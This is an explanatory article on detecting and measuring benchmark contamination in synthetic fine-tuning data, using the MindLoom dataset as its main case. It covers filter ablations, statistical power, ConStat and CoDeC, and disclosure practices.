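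Forgetting also occurred in OLMo-7B. Four copies of each question raised its average score by 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of this gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points.

Models have much less opportunity to forget during fine-tuning, because it comes near the end of training, uses little data and often repeats it. When Bordt and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens after the leak, forgetting levelled off before the advantage from the leak disappeared. A test question in MindLoom's file of 9,230 examples would recur in every epoch, with no large body of new text after it.

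A model may still remember a test after its score has returned to normal. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four small models on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP tests among the first 2 billion. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. They then trained both groups on the benchmarks' official training splits, which contain no test questions. The contaminated models again scored higher, usually by more than 2 points and by up to 4.

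A lead of this size on GSM8K is close to the margin of error, which is about ±3.8 points (95% interval) for the difference between two models that score near 50% on its 1,319 questions. The pattern is more convincing than any single result because it appeared on both benchmarks and in nearly every model.

When the leak was followed by supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models led only on the leaked benchmarks. When it was followed by reinforcement learning with GRPO, which rewards a model for the better of several attempts at a problem, they also had a smaller lead on two other tests, GSMPlus and HumanEval. This supports the view that some of the gain is real learning, although the lead on GSMPlus may just reflect the same leak, because its questions are altered versions of GSM8K questions. HumanEval has no such connection to MBPP.

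Even if a source filter works perfectly, fine-tuning on the filtered data can restore an advantage from a leak in the base model's pretraining. If a Qwen model's pretraining data included a test, fine-tuning it on clean mathematics problems might raise its score partly by making what it learned from the test usable again. The developer would then credit the new data with a gain that came partly from the leak.

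## Testing whether a reported score can be trusted

After filtering, a developer still has to show that the reported scores measure performance on unseen problems. The evidence has to come from the scores themselves or from the trained model, because the number of dropped items gives no information about the items the filters missed or how much those items raised the scores.

### What MindLoom's scores can show

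Shen and colleagues fine-tuned four Qwen models on MindLoom's 9,230 examples for three epochs. The table gives first-attempt accuracy before and after fine-tuning on the three benchmarks whose derived items they removed.

| Model | SciBench | HLE | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4% → 53.6% | 4.7% → 6.0% | 30.0% → 40.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.6% → 57.1% | 4.8% → 6.6% | 36.7% → 46.7% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 53.2% → 66.2% | 6.0% → 7.6% | 36.7% → 60.0% |
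| Qwen3.5 9B | 51.7% → 71.4% | 6.2% → 8.1% | 40.0% → 66.7% |

Every score rose, but all the MindLoom models trained on source-filtered data, so the table can't show what the source filter changed. Despite its name, the paper's "w/o Filter" ablation keeps the source filter and leaves out only the answer check. Scores in this ablation fell far below those of the untrained models. Qwen3 8B dropped to 29.2% on SciBench and 13.3% on AIME 2025, probably because it trained on many wrong answers. Leaving out the source filter should, if anything, raise scores.

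Chance also limits what these scores can show. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

At 50% accuracy, the standard error of a score is 9.1 points for AIME 2025 (30 questions), 1.9 for SciBench (692) and 1.0 for HLE (2,500). The difference between two independent scores has a standard error about 1.4 times as large. A 10-point gain on AIME 2025 is three more correct answers, which is less than one standard error of the difference.

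Comparing benchmarks gives a little more information. The February and November 2025 rounds of the HMMT mathematics contest are similar to AIME 2025 but were not in MindLoom's corpus. If leaked AIME questions had raised the AIME scores, the gain should be larger on AIME than on HMMT. The average gain across the four models is 17.5 points on AIME 2025, 18.3 on the February HMMT and 17.5 on the November HMMT.

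For SciBench, the fairest comparison is with the models trained on DeepSeek's solutions to the original problems. MindLoom leads them by an average of 5.6 points on SciBench. On three benchmarks that weren't sources of seeds, its average lead is 6.4 points (ChemBench), 5.1 (MedQA) and 3.5 (CS-Bench), so SciBench doesn't stand out here either. However, the DeepSeek solutions probably also include SciBench questions inherited through MMLU-Pro, so the effect of any leak would partly cancel out in this comparison.

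HLE gives the tightest limit on how much leaked questions could have inflated the scores. The models answer so few of its questions that memorising even 5% of them would nearly double the score. Training on MindLoom raised scores by 1.2 to 1.9 points, while training on OpenThought, a competing dataset, raised them by 0.9 to 1.3 points. Leaks could still explain part of MindLoom's small lead, but they can't have added much more than 1.9 points unless clean MindLoom data would have lowered the score.

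### The missing experiment

To measure what the filters do, a developer would train the same base model on three versions of the data:

1. No filter.
2. The source filter only.
3. The source filter and a content search.

All three need the same number of examples, since more data can raise scores by itself. Without its source filter, MindLoom would have had about 490 extra examples after the answer check. The developer could replace 490 examples in the training file with these and leave the rest unchanged. The examples removed should match the ones added in subject and difficulty. Otherwise the unfiltered version might do better on SciBench just because it contains more physics.

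Each model then takes the held-out benchmark and a fresh benchmark of the same kind that could not have leaked, such as the AIME 2026 exam for AIME 2025. Let H be a score on the held-out benchmark and F a score on the fresh one. The part of the gain that is specific to the held-out benchmark is the difference-in-differences

D = (H_unfiltered − H_filtered) − (F_unfiltered − F_filtered).

Subtracting the change on the fresh benchmark removes any general improvement from the extra examples. Suppose the scores are as follows (these numbers are invented):

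| Training data | Held-out benchmark | Fresh benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 51% |
| Source filter | 60% | 50% |
| Source filter and content search | 59% | 50% |

For the source filter, D = (64 − 60) − (51 − 50) = 3 points. The content search removes another (60 − 59) − (50 − 50) = 1 point. The lower scores on the fresh benchmark don't matter because D depends only on changes in each score.

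The calculation assumes that, without a leak, the swapped examples would change both scores equally. This assumption can fail if one benchmark is much harder than the other or uses a different answer format. Format alone can produce large gains. *MeditronFO* describes a model whose MMLU-Pro score rose by 16.2 points after fine-tuning, mostly because the scoring program could now read its answers. The program failed to read 40.7% of the answers before fine-tuning and 2.0% afterwards.

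Even in this invented example, a 3-point effect would be hard to confirm. If each benchmark has 1,000 questions and the two models differ in correctness on 20% of them, the standard error of D is about

√(0.2/1,000 + 0.2/1,000) = 2.0 points,

so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 7. For an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point effect at the usual 5% significance level, each benchmark would need about 3,500 questions. Repeating the training with different random seeds and averaging would help, since some of the disagreement between models is noise from individual runs.

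The test therefore needs a benchmark where a leak would visibly change the score. The next table gives estimates of that change for MindLoom, assuming that every removed record came from a different question, that 85% of these records would have passed the answer check, and that training on them raises accuracy on their source questions by 20 points.

| Benchmark | Benchmark-derived examples without the filter | Largest share of questions affected | Resulting rise in score | Standard error of the difference between two models |
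|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 3 | 10% | 2.0 points | 13 points |
| SciBench | 160 | 23% | 4.6 points | 2.7 points |
| HLE | 330 | 13% | 2.6 points | 0.7 points |

The standard error for HLE is small because accuracy is near 7%. HLE is the best of the three benchmarks for the experiment, and AIME 2025 is practically useless. The larger problem with HLE is finding or writing new questions of the same kind.

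### Published experiments that come close

There seems to be no published study that trains all three versions on real generated data. Several cover part of the design.

Kocyigit and Yildirim apply the same difference-in-differences formula to their contaminated and clean models, with GSM8K as the leaked benchmark and GSMPlus as the comparison. The part of the gain specific to GSM8K grew with model size after supervised fine-tuning but shrank after reinforcement learning, because the larger models also improved on GSMPlus. If the leak raised the GSMPlus scores, the formula understates the inflation. The published error bars account for the limited number of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

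For fine-tuning, the nearest match is the smaller-dose experiment of Spiesberger and colleagues, which replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary examples with rewritten test items. The results depended heavily on training length. After five epochs, Qwen3 8B scored 59.4% on the mysteries whose duplicates it had seen, and the clean version scored 59.5%. After ten epochs, the scores were 73.6% and 60.4%. An experiment with MindLoom's three epochs might therefore find no effect on the leaked questions, but that wouldn't show that the same data is safe for longer training.

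*When Benchmarks Leak* also keeps the number of training examples equal. It compares models trained on a mix of ordinary instructions and leaked MMLU or TruthfulQA items with models trained only on ordinary instructions.

Even exact copies don't always raise a score measurably. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports an experiment in which the training data included three copies of six benchmarks. The score on the AMC 2023 contest was 77.5% with and without the leak, but on Minerva Math the contaminated model scored 44.5%, compared with 37.5% for a model trained on 1.2 million clean examples. A developer who tested only on AMC 2023 would have concluded that the leak had no effect.

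These studies add whole tests or close rewrites to the training data. None measures the effect of training on the material a source filter removes, which is a mixture of near copies, fragments and problems changed beyond recognition.

### Comparing flagged and unflagged questions

Outsiders usually can't retrain a model, but they can often run it on the benchmark again. If a search has flagged some of the benchmark's questions as possible leaks, the simplest check is to compare the model's accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on the rest.

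Testing a reported score requires an audit like the one Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026) published in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*. They searched 6.07 million training examples for overlap with six benchmarks. No question had an exact copy, but 275 of the 1,324 questions in MATH-hard, or 20.8%, shared a run of 13 words with a training example. For the other five benchmarks, the share was below 1%. Chanda and colleagues say that these matches need a closer look and do not treat them as confirmed leaks. They report a single MATH-hard score for each model, and that score includes the flagged questions.

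Scoring the 1,049 unflagged questions separately would require no further training. At 30% accuracy, the difference between the flagged and unflagged scores would have a standard error of about 3 points, so the comparison could detect a large leak but not a small one.

The flagged questions may also be easier or harder than the rest. Scoring the base model on both groups helps correct for this. Spiesberger and colleagues' results for Qwen3 8B after ten epochs show why the correction matters and how the check can fail.

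| Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.4% | 51.2% | 4.2 points |
| Exact copies of the seen half | 99.2% | 65.6% | 33.6 points |
| Semantic duplicates of the seen half | 73.6% | 68.9% | 4.7 points |

Training on exact copies produces a clear gap between scores on the seen and unseen halves. With semantic duplicates, the gap is only half a point wider than it was before training, because the score on the unseen half rose almost as much as the score on the seen half. This check therefore works best for memorised copies, which a text search already finds most easily. A small gap is poor evidence that the data is free of the rewritten items that a generator model produces.

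### Newer problems

A problem written after a model's training ended can't have leaked into that training. Both Qwen3 models in the MindLoom experiments came out before the November 2025 HMMT contest, and MindLoom training raised their scores on it by 6.7 and 16.7 points. On AIME 2025, held before either model came out, each gained 10 points. The gains therefore don't seem confined to older problems, but each contest has only 30 questions, so the measured gains could be far off.

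The contest has to be later than every model and dataset involved. DeepSeek V3.2, which wrote the MindLoom data, was released around the time of the November contest, so its release date doesn't rule out exposure to the contest problems as clearly as Qwen3's does.

Chanda and colleagues use dates to argue that parts of their training data are clean. For example, the T0 collection dates from October 2021, so it can't contain the questions of GPQA, which appeared in November 2023. This argument is sound for T0, but one of their base models is Qwen3.5 9B, which came out years after GPQA, so its pretraining data could include the questions.

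A new contest question may also reuse an idea or an exact problem from an earlier competition. Difficulty varies from year to year, so a lower score on a new exam doesn't by itself indicate that the old one leaked. A fair comparison needs other models' scores on both exams.

### Reworded and matched benchmarks

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) turns that comparison into a statistical test. It defines contamination by its effect, so a model counts as contaminated if it does much better on a benchmark than its score on a similar reference benchmark would predict.

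The test first scores a set of reference models on both benchmarks and fits a smooth curve, h, that predicts the original score from the reference score. For the model under suspicion, the estimated inflation is

δ = S_original − h(S_reference).

In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. The curve predicts 37% on the original benchmark, but the model scores 72%, so δ is 35 points. The test repeatedly resamples both the questions and the reference models to estimate how much of the gap could be due to chance.

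The choice of reference benchmark determines what kind of inflation the test can detect:

| Reference benchmark | What a gap suggests |
|---|---|
| The same questions, reworded | The model memorised the wording |
| New questions of the same type | The model learned these particular questions |
| Another benchmark for the same skill | The model learned something specific to this benchmark |

Dekoninck and colleagues tried ConStat on 61 models they had deliberately contaminated. It detected 89% of the models trained on the original wording when given reworded questions, and 98% of all 61 when given new questions of the same type. The best earlier method detected 85% and 71% respectively, even with thresholds tuned on clean data that a real investigator wouldn't have. Using ConStat, the researchers also found signs of contamination in public models, including Mistral 7B, Llama 3 70B and Yi 34B.

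MindLoom's published scores allow a rough version of the calculation. A straight line fitted to the results of the 16 models not trained on MindLoom data predicts a model's AIME 2025 score from its average HMMT score. The four MindLoom models scored 40.0%, 46.7%, 60.0% and 66.7%, compared with predictions of 37.5%, 46.0%, 53.2% and 61.7%, so they beat the predictions by 3.7 points on average. This difference is about one question, and all four models answered the same 30 questions, so there is no good reason to suspect a leak.

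ConStat can miss contamination that many models share. If most reference models were trained on GSM8K, their inflated scores become the curve's baseline. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that it makes the test less likely to flag a clean model.

Within-benchmark gains are a more serious problem for synthetic data. These gains can extend to new questions of the same type, in which case a gap will appear only on a different benchmark. That gap is hard to interpret, because scores on two benchmarks for the same skill can differ for reasons unrelated to contamination.

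### Probing the trained model

CoDeC, a method from NVIDIA, uses a model's token probabilities to look for signs that it was trained on a benchmark (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*). Examples in a prompt usually help a model predict similar text. If the model has already been trained on the dataset the examples come from, they add little and may disrupt what it has memorised.

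For each item in the benchmark, the program:

1. Measures the average log-probability that the model gives to the item's text.
2. Puts one or more other items from the same benchmark in front of it.
3. Measures the log-probability of the original item again.

The CoDeC score is the percentage of items on which the extra text makes the model less confident. About 100 items are enough for a stable score, so the method suits SciBench much better than AIME 2025.

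On models with known training data, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 89.6% for the best alternative. Fine-tuning four models on ten datasets raised the CoDeC score above 90% in every case. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%. Zawalski and colleagues recommend treating a score as a warning if it is above 80% or well above other models' scores on the same benchmark. They tested more than 40 recent models on common benchmarks, and most scored well below the warning level.

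The method still works when the training data is reworded, since training on altered or incomplete MMLU questions still gave high scores on the original ones. But a model fine-tuned on some MMLU questions also scored high on others that were not in its training data. A high score on MATH-500 could therefore mean that the model was trained on the test problems, or only on MATH's official training problems. A highly varied benchmark can also raise the score, because unrelated examples act as noise.

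The most useful check on a fine-tuning dataset is to compare the base model with the fine-tuned one. If the CoDeC score for SciBench rises from 20% before fine-tuning to 85% after it, the fine-tuning data is the most likely cause, and the developer can search it again. If the base model already scored 85%, the exposure came earlier. Developers often compute the fine-tuning loss only on the answers, so a check that uses only the questions could miss some of the change.

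NVIDIA used CoDeC alongside the text search in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*. The two methods make different mistakes because the search needs the training data, while CoDeC needs only the model. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* warns against relying on contamination detection for reasoning models, so a low CoDeC score should not count as proof that a model is uncontaminated.

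### What the base model had already seen

A filter on the fine-tuning data can't remove what the base model learned in pretraining. The best-known example is Qwen2.5 and MATH-500. Several groups found in 2025 that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5-Math's score on this test even when the rewards were random. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question, and it completed more than half of the questions word for word. Llama 3.1 8B did this for only about 4%. The Qwen model completed none of the tested problems that were published after Qwen2.5, so it had almost certainly seen many of the MATH-500 questions.

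Kocyigit and Yildirim found that clean fine-tuning can restore the advantage from such a leak. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that the effect of fine-tuning depended on how many copies of the MATH test the model had seen in pretraining. Fine-tuning on MATH's training split reduced the test loss when the model had seen fewer than ten copies. With ten copies it had no effect, and with more it significantly increased the loss, perhaps because the new solutions interfered with memorised ones.

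Comparing two fine-tuning datasets on the same base model therefore only partly corrects for the model's earlier exposure to the benchmark. The exposure cancels out if it adds the same amount to both scores. But one dataset may elicit more of the memorized material than the other, and the developer would mistake the higher score for evidence of better data.

For MindLoom, this concern is greatest on MATH-500, where the models already scored between 82.4% and 89.2% before training, and training added 0.8 to 4.4 points. Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 are newer than the models in the 2025 study, so its evidence doesn't establish what data they were trained on. Qwen3's training data is not public, so outsiders can't check it directly.

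A reported score is easier to check when the base model's training data is public. *Olmo 3* searched its midtraining data for every split of the benchmarks in its evaluation suite, including the training splits, which it sometimes used to get more test questions. Anyone can also search the published data for the benchmark they want to use. If no such model is suitable, a developer can repeat the comparison on base models from different companies and put more weight on problems newer than all of those models.

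### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a filter much better if they know what it removed from each part of the data. *MeditronFO* publishes a table of this kind for its medical training data. Here are its main columns:

| Training set | Rows before the search | Matches with MedMCQA | Matches with PubMedQA | Rows removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing medical questions | 216,285 | 2,856 | 1,000 | 4,113 |
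| Synthetic questions based on them | 214,648 | 36 | 0 | 59 |
| Questions written from clinical guidelines | 145,367 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Synthetic patient cases | 24,061 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 600,361 | 2,892 | 1,000 | 4,197 |

A second table shows the later steps, in which the developers removed 20,292 malformed rows and 41,984 rows for which the teacher model never reached the expected answer. This leaves 533,888 rows, so every missing row is accounted for.

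The 0.7% total alone would not have shown that almost all the matches were in the existing questions, including exactly 1,000 from PubMedQA. PubMedQA has 1,000 questions with expert labels, so the loader had probably taken in the whole labelled set.

These counts also point to a possible gap. To write each synthetic question, the generator model received five randomly chosen existing questions as examples. The paper describes the search as coming after generation, so the 4,113 benchmark questions were probably still in the pool at that point. They made up 1.9% of it, and the chance that a prompt contained at least one was about

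1 − (1 − 0.019)⁵ ≈ 9%.

That would be nearly 20,000 synthetic questions, of which the text search removed 59. Most of the others may be harmless, since the generator had to write something new. But a provenance record would show how many synthetic questions had a test question among their five examples, which would let readers judge the risk.

A report on a filtered dataset should also include the following:

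| Disclosure | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Blocklist, search rule and order of the filters | Repeat the filtering and compare the counts |
| IDs of flagged benchmark questions | Rescore any model without them |
| Number of questions and an interval for each score | Tell a real lead from chance |
| Scores before fine-tuning, with the same answer-reading rule | Separate new skill from a change of format |
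| Names and versions of the base and generator models | Check for earlier exposure |
| Benchmarks used to make development decisions | Know which scores are not independent tests |

The answer-reading rule belongs on this list because it can change the size of a reported gain. *MeditronFO* scored the multiple-choice tests with a strict rule and again with a more forgiving one. The average gain for one model, OLMo-2 32B, fell from 4.9 points under the strict rule to 1.7 under the forgiving one.

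The last row covers a route that no filter on the training data can block. If developers repeatedly test a model, look at its mistakes and adjust the training data, they fit the model to the test even if no question enters the training file. Choosing between checkpoints by their benchmark scores has a similar effect. Alibaba's *IndustryLLM* (2026) is unusually open about this. The developers removed exact copies of questions from IndustryBench, their own test of industrial knowledge, and searched for shared word sequences. But they had used the model's errors on IndustryBench to guide their work on the data, and they knew the search could miss paraphrases. They therefore call the benchmark a "developmental diagnostic" rather than a blind test.

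The model scored 2.12 out of 3 on IndustryBench, while a much larger Qwen model scored 2.11. A lead that small would mean little even on an independent test. Better evidence is that the additional pretraining raised the share of exact matches by 3.0 points (95% interval 2.1 to 3.9) on a separate task, turning buyers' requests into structured queries.

The same disclosure would help with MindLoom. Shen and colleagues tried several values for two of its settings, and the defaults are the values that scored highest. If those trials used the reported benchmarks, the final scores are slightly inflated for a reason unrelated to the source filter.
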